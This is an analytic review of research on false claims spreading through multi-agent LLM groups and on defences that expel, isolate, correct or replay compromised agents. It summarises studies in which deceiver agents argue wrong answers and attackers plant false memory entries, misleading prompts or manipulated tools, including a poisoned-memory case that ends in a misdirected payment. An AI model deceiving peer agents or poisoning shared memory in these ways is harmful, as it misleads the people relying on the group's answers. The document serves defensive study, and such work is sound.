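*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports reproduction numbers for false claims among six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Under attack, the number was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring, 1.13 when every agent heard every other, and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. When one compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round, the number was 1.04 or 1.05, depending on the table. Taken at face value, these last figures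 suggest that a single early falsehood could spread just enough to sustain itself.

However, Jamshidi did not obtain these numbers by counting new adopters. The paper first assigns a probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j:

P_ij = σ(β₁ c_j − β₂ D_ij + β₃ S_ij)

Here c_j is the source's confidence in the claim, D_ij is the disagreement between the two agents, S_ij is the influence the network gives the source, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents.

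The result depends heavily on the three β coefficients, which the paper doesn't list among its experimental settings. If all three were 0, every link would have a probability of 0.5, and a fully connected group of six would score 2.5 whatever its agents did. Extra links also increase the sum unless the probabilities fall enough to offset them. This may partly explain why the score rises from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve, although Abedini and colleagues found that larger groups were generally harder to mislead. The formula also counts agents that have already adopted the claim, even though they can't become new adopters.

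The average that Jamshidi's paper reports is also an inexact threshold. In the paper's equations, the largest eigenvalue of the table of probabilities determines whether false claims grow or die out, and the average can be above one while this eigenvalue is below one.

Several of the results conflict. Groups without an attacker have a reproduction number of 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. A single model working alone also gets 0.34, although it has no other agent to pass a claim to. The average number of agents in a cascade reaches 7.6 in groups that the paper describes as having six. The estimates therefore can't show whether a false claim would persist after its source leaves.

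An experimenter could learn more by counting, in each round after the deceiver leaves, how many honest agents newly adopt the claim and how many already held it. Yan and colleagues' citation traces come closest to such a count. In those traces, the claim persisted after the deceiver left but did not visibly spread.

### What the equations leave out

An agent in these models responds to how strongly the others believe something, not to their reasons for believing it. A detailed eyewitness account and a bare assertion have the same effect if the speakers are equally sure, and one decisive argument can't change a whole group's mind in a single message. In the models, agents also respond directly to each other's beliefs. Real agents can respond only to each other's messages, which in Huang and colleagues' chatroom often did not reveal what an agent privately believed.

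These models also omit the text in the prompt, and this omission matters more for the question of leaving. In the worked example, a deceiver that leaves drops out of the average at once. If the record is kept, however, the honest agents reread its old messages every time they speak, so it can still influence them.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, study a system in which old text does affect the agents. Their 24 agents agree on a meaningless five-letter label, and each remembers the last 20 labels it has heard. An agent hears about one label per round, so replacing its whole memory takes about 20 rounds. Groups with longer memories took longer to agree. If a deceiver left such a group, its labels would stay in the other agents' memories until newer ones replaced them.

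Minegishi and colleagues mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family and filled each one's memory with its own label. None of the agents was deceptive or instructed to be stubborn. In all seven families, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label, even though that model's agents also shifted at first. They suggest that stronger models follow the majority in their own memory more closely, so a few different labels have less effect on what they say. A deceiver running on a stronger model than its listeners might have a similar advantage, but these agents exchanged labels without arguing, and no label was right or wrong, so the result may not apply to a real discussion.

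False testimony never drops off Yan and colleagues' testimony board, which suggests a second explanation for their exit result. The honest agents may have become tied to a false conclusion, as in case three, or they may have stayed open to correction while the testimony kept influencing them in every round, much as a deceiver that never left would. Deleting the testimony when the deceiver leaves would help to distinguish these explanations. The agents should recover if the testimony was still influencing them, but deleting it should change little if they are tied to conclusions they have already drawn.

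## Removing the deceiver and repairing what it left

After an operator silences a deceiver, other agents can still read its claim, so the operator may also have to edit the record, correct the honest agents that believed the claim, and clean up any notes those agents have saved.

A repair can stop a group from agreeing on the decoy without helping it find the truth. Some defences mostly make agents more doubtful, so a group that would have been wrong ends up undecided. This is an improvement if acting on a false answer would be harmful.

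### Removing the speaker

Experimenters know which agent is the deceiver. An operator usually has to work it out, and may remove the wrong one.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, compared several defences that have to find the attackers themselves. Attackers compromised some agents in each group through misleading prompts, false entries in memory or manipulated tools. A defence called AgentXposed questions agents that it suspects and expels those it judges malicious. G-Safeguard looks for anomalies in the pattern of messages and cuts the suspects' connections. INFA-Guard, the researchers' own system, also corrects agents that the attackers have misled. The table shows how often the majority gave the right answer after three rounds, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

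| Attack | No defence | Expelling suspects (AgentXposed) | Cutting connections (G-Safeguard) | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 41.7% | 51.7% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 81.7% | 65.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| False entries in memory | 63.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

When AgentXposed expelled suspects, the group's accuracy on the mathematics questions was almost 17 points lower than when nothing was done. It may have expelled honest agents that were answering correctly. The questioning may also lower accuracy by itself, because a version that redirects suspects instead of expelling them reduced accuracy too, to 75.0%.

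Cutting connections worked much better, and on the mathematics questions INFA-Guard's extra step of correcting misled agents added nothing. With either INFA-Guard or G-Safeguard, only 6.7% of agents were wrong after the first round, so there was little left to repair. INFA-Guard did better against the other two attacks, but it also detects attackers differently from G-Safeguard, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the correction step.

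### Correcting the agents it misled

Honest agents can't be relied on to correct each other. Becker and colleagues ran five-agent debates in which some agents had read a false passage. Of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer, only 10% to 36% had the right one by their last turn. When the uninformed majority won, it was mainly by outvoting the others. The misinformed agents still had the false passage in their prompts, although an operator could have deleted it. An agent misled by a deceiver may likewise still have the deceiver's messages in its prompt.

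INFA-Guard therefore corrects such agents from outside. It looks for what Zhou and colleagues call "infected" agents, which the attacker does not control but whose answers have gone from right to wrong. A trained neural network uses the changes in each agent's messages between rounds to estimate the probability that the attacker controls the agent and the probability that the agent is infected.

The system also uses the layout of the network. An infected agent must have picked up the claim from an attacker or another infected agent, so it should have at least one of them as a neighbour. If a suspect has no such neighbour, either the suspicion is a false alarm or the detector has missed an attacker or infected agent nearby.

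INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. The replacement keeps the network connected, which matters most when the attacker is at the centre. An infected agent stays in the network, but GPT-4o rewrites its reply.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much this correction helps beyond dealing with the attackers. They let the attackers act for one round, then guarded against either the attackers alone or both the attackers and the infected agents. Leaving the infected agents uncorrected raised attack success in round three by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The false content therefore continued to cause harm through agents the attackers had never controlled.

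They also tested the system without its repair step. The share of agents giving wrong or malicious responses rose to 12.9%, and the share of tasks on which the majority succeeded fell to 86.5%. Leaving out any other component did less harm.

INFA-Guard prevents damage more clearly than it reverses it. On the common-sense questions, it stopped wrong answers from spreading, but the share of agents in error hardly fell, from 24.3% after the first round to 23.3% after the third. Without a defence, that share rose from 36.0% to 59.3%. Under tool attacks, the share with INFA-Guard fell from 6.2% to 2.1%.

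Some of the accuracy may also come from the guard rather than the group. The prompt for rewriting a reply instructs GPT-4o to remove misleading content, but it also includes "Give the correct answer". GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and an operator with a trusted model that can answer the question has less need for a discussion. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because INFA-Guard also helped agents running on Qwen3-235B, a newer model. On the common-sense questions, their majority was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% under G-Safeguard and 16.7% with no defence.

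INFA-Guard requires little extra computation. It added 7.2% to the text the models read and 9.3% to the text they wrote, whereas a defence in which a separate reviewer checks every message added 227% and 75%. However, its detector needs training data from simulated attacks with every attacker and infected agent labelled, and it can act only after at least one round of discussion.

### Repairing the source and replaying what followed

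Correcting each misled agent separately leaves the shared source of their errors in place. Suppose that in the turnip story, Hannah's lie misleads Amelia, whose message then misleads Ella. An operator could rewrite Amelia's and Ella's messages, or correct Hannah's testimony and have both agents write new messages.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the turnip experiment, use the second approach in *PropGuard*. The system records every agent's state in every round, including the messages it received, its memory and the output of its tools. A small model trained for the purpose starts from the most suspicious states and follows the connections between them. Another model then judges which of these states are harmful and finds those with no harmful state before them. PropGuard repairs only those, for example by cleaning a memory entry or regenerating a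 reply. The agents whose later messages depended on them then respond again in the original order.

To measure the benefit of repair and replay, Yan, Zhang and colleagues replaced that step with pruning, which simply cuts out the harmful material. The table gives the share of tasks on which the majority answered correctly or, for tool attacks, resisted the attack:

| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Repair and replay |
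|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Manipulated tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| False entries in memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Pruning alone achieved just under four fifths of the improvement in each case, and repair and replay added another 7 to 10 points. The share of agents giving wrong or malicious responses fell by only 3 to 4.4 points when repair replaced pruning. The majority answer therefore improved more than one would expect from the fall in bad responses, perhaps because pruning also discards useful information. Pruning may also remove harmful messages from honest agents, so its results may not reflect only the removal of the deceiver.

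PropGuard's repairs depend less on outside knowledge than INFA-Guard's, because GPT-4o-mini both runs the agents and writes the repairs. But once the misleading text is removed, the agents can still use what the model already knows to answer a common-sense question, though that knowledge doesn't help in the turnip example.

Replay should still help in the turnip stories. Every agent there reads the whole testimony board, so everything written after the lie depends on it, and a full replay would amount to rerunning the discussion without the lie. Yan and colleagues ran a close equivalent, in which the fifth agent left without testifying, and most of the groups found the truth. Replacing the lie with true testimony might also work, but nobody has tested either repair.

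The comparison between PropGuard and INFA-Guard also shows how much such results depend on who runs the test. Both papers used GPT-4o-mini agents, randomly connected networks, three rounds and the same sources of tool and memory attacks. In its creators' tests, INFA-Guard protected the majority in 98.3% of tool attacks and 96.7% of memory attacks. When Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested it against their own system, PropGuard, it did so in 85.0% and 86.7%. The attacks differed in strength between the two papers, and the model writing INFA-Guard's repairs may have differed too. Still, neither team's figures reliably predict how a defence will perform elsewhere.

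PropGuard takes longer to run than the simpler defences that analyse only the message network, and it needs much more complete records. When the researchers gave it only the agents' replies, the majority's accuracy under memory attacks fell from 93.3% to 73.3%. Replay also discards honest work that came after the lie, and it can't reverse actions outside the discussion, such as a payment an agent has already sent because of a false claim.

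### Cleaning saved memory

A false claim can also outlast the discussion if an agent has saved it. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an early version of this problem. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, manipulated agents spread false or toxic knowledge through persuasion, and the knowledge persisted through retrieval, in which a system looks up stored text and adds it to an agent's prompt. An operator who removes the manipulated agent would therefore also have to find what it left in the stored text.

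*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured each step between saving false content and acting on it. It tested single agents rather than groups, but the attacker is absent when the damage occurs, as a deceiver is after leaving a discussion. In the first session, the agent encounters the attacker's content during an ordinary task. In a later session, a normal user gives the agent a task that contains no trace of the attack.

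In one example, a document gives a temporary procedure for paying a supplier, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the expiry date, and on 13 July it uses the saved version to send a payment to an obsolete account.

Chen and colleagues ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the attacker's content got this far:

| Step | Share of all cases |
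|---|---|
| The memory system accepts a new entry | 91.1% |
| The attacker's content remains in memory | 84.2% |
| The agent recalls it in the later task | 76.1% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% |
| The whole sequence ends in the intended harm | 50.3% |

Memory systems filtered out little of the content. The largest drop came when agents decided whether to use the content they had recalled. Agents that adopted the content nearly always caused the harm.

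To test repair, Chen and colleagues returned to copies of the poisoned memory and gave every agent the same general request to clean it up. The request did not name the false content. They then checked whether that content was gone and whether every sound memory that the case required had survived. The first three figures below come from their results, and the last follows by subtraction:

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
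|---|---|
| False content gone, all required memories kept | 56.1% |
| False content gone, at least one required memory lost | 30.2% |
| False content still there, all required memories kept | 6.4% |
| False content still there, at least one required memory lost | 7.3% |

The agents removed the false content in 86.3% of cases, but in more than a third of these they also destroyed something they should have kept. In the supplier example, a bad repair might delete valid delivery preferences along with the obsolete account. The standard is strict, because losing even one required memory counts as a failure. An operator who knows exactly which claim is false could also make a more precise request, which might do less damage.

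How well repair worked varied with the agent software, even when the memory system was the same. With a memory system called A-MEM, agents running on the OpenClaw software made a clean repair in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the language model. Agents running on other software, Hermes, did so in 21% to 49%. These figures come from one run per case, with a language model judging most steps. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time.

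OpenClaw and Hermes are closer to working products than the groups in the other experiments, but Chen and colleagues ran them in isolated environments with simulated services. None of the repair experiments described here follows a live platform after its operator removes a deceptive agent.

### Warning the agents and checking their claims

Some interventions leave the source alone and change how the other agents treat it. Of those that Becker and colleagues tested, the one with the least overhead adds one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information may be unreliable. It requires no additional messages.

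When all three agents in a debate had read the false passage, the warning clearly improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The gain reached 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when the group took the last speaker's answer. When only one agent had read the passage, the warning helped less often, and the gains were 6 to 10 points, because the two agents that hadn't read it usually outvoted the third anyway.

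In these tests, the warning did not clearly lower accuracy when the passage was true or when there was no passage. The changes ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. An operator could therefore use the warning without knowing whether any agent is lying.

This warning raises the share of correct answers, so it does help groups recover the truth. But the agents had the warning from the beginning and could check the passage against the model's existing knowledge. Adding a warning after a deceiver leaves is a different test, because by then agents may have built their own arguments on the deceiver's claim.

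Yan and colleagues' agents failed despite a similar warning in their shared instructions: "At most one participant may be an unreliable source." The study has no version without this line, so its effect is unknown, and the groups might have done even worse without it. But agents can't tell from such a warning whether Hannah or Lucas is the unreliable one.

Becker and colleagues also tested a verifier, an additional agent that sends one message per debate, just before the vote, listing unsupported claims. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy. On the moral questions, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 7 points and GLM's by 8. They think the verifier failed because it speaks after the agents have already stated their solutions, but this remains a hypothesis because they did not test an earlier verifier.

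Choosing how the group makes its decision can also limit the damage without extra work. With one misinformed agent in three, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than taking the last speaker's answer on the moral questions and, for one model, on the common-sense questions too. The misinformed agent sometimes spoke last and so decided the group's answer. When all three agents were misinformed, taking the last speaker's answer was as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate. Voting is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects one deceiver, but its advantage may disappear once the deceiver has misled most of the group.

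### Adding observers who have seen nothing

Yan and colleagues' three observers rarely adopted either testimony, but their effect on the outcome depended on whether they spoke.

In one version, the observers read the finished discussion and judged it without taking part. A majority of them chose the truth in 32 runs, about as often as the honest participants (31), but chose the decoy in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. An operator could use such observers as a second opinion, though this would require three more agents to read the record. If the observers disagreed with the participants, the operator would have reason to hold off on acting on the answer.

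In the other version, the observers commented after each round and the participants read their comments. Decoy majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but the observers also prevented some truth majorities and left more groups undecided.

Part of the 90% may come from how the votes are counted. A decoy majority needs three votes among the four honest participants, but four of seven when the three observers are included. If all the observers abstain, every participant has to choose the decoy to reach that majority. The size of this effect depends on whether the comparison group also includes the silent observers' votes.

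### Adding an honest agent that runs on another model

Observers make the group more cautious but no better at solving the problem. Adding an agent that runs on a different language model may improve the group's ability to solve it, because that agent is less likely to make the same mistakes as the others.

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates between one deceiver and two honest agents, all running on the same model. They gave the deceiver a plausible wrong answer to each problem and told it to argue for that answer without hedging. They then kept the deceiver but replaced one honest agent with another running on GPT-OSS-120B.

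The table shows how often groups lost a correct answer. It covers problems that every honest agent solved at first, and gives the share on which at least one of them was wrong at the end:

| Original honest agents and task | No deceiver | Deceiver, honest agents on one model | Deceiver, one honest agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
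| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

(Groups without a deceiver have three honest agents that could lose the answer and the others have two, so the last two columns are the fairest comparison.)

The replacement reduced the losses in every setting, even though the deceiver kept speaking. In the Llama groups, the honest agents also recovered from mistakes more often. When they changed an answer after the first round, the new answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 13% before the replacement. Unlike the observers, the new agent both protected correct answers and helped the group find them.

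However, these rates count the new agent as one of the two honest agents. If GPT-OSS is better at mathematics or harder to persuade, the rates would improve even if it did not help the remaining Llama agent. Nilayam and colleagues also used problems with answers that agents can check, and a second model would help less in a dispute about which witness is lying.

INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of an agent already in the group. Replacing it with a trusted agent on a different model might work better, because that agent could bring knowledge the group lacks, but no experiment here combines INFA-Guard with such an agent.

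The main risk is that the newcomer is itself a deceiver. In Llama groups with no other deceiver, the honest agents finished with 42% of answers correct. That figure was 71% when one of the three places went to an honest GPT-OSS agent and 22% when it went to a deceptive one. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability, the probability of deception above which adding the newcomer does more harm than good. They use the share of first-round changes that end in a wrong answer, which gives a break-even point of about 98% for these groups. Using final accuracy instead gives only 59%, because an honest newcomer raises accuracy by 29 points and a deceptive one lowers it by 20. The lower figure is the safer guide for an operator, since a deceptive newcomer did much of its damage after the first round.
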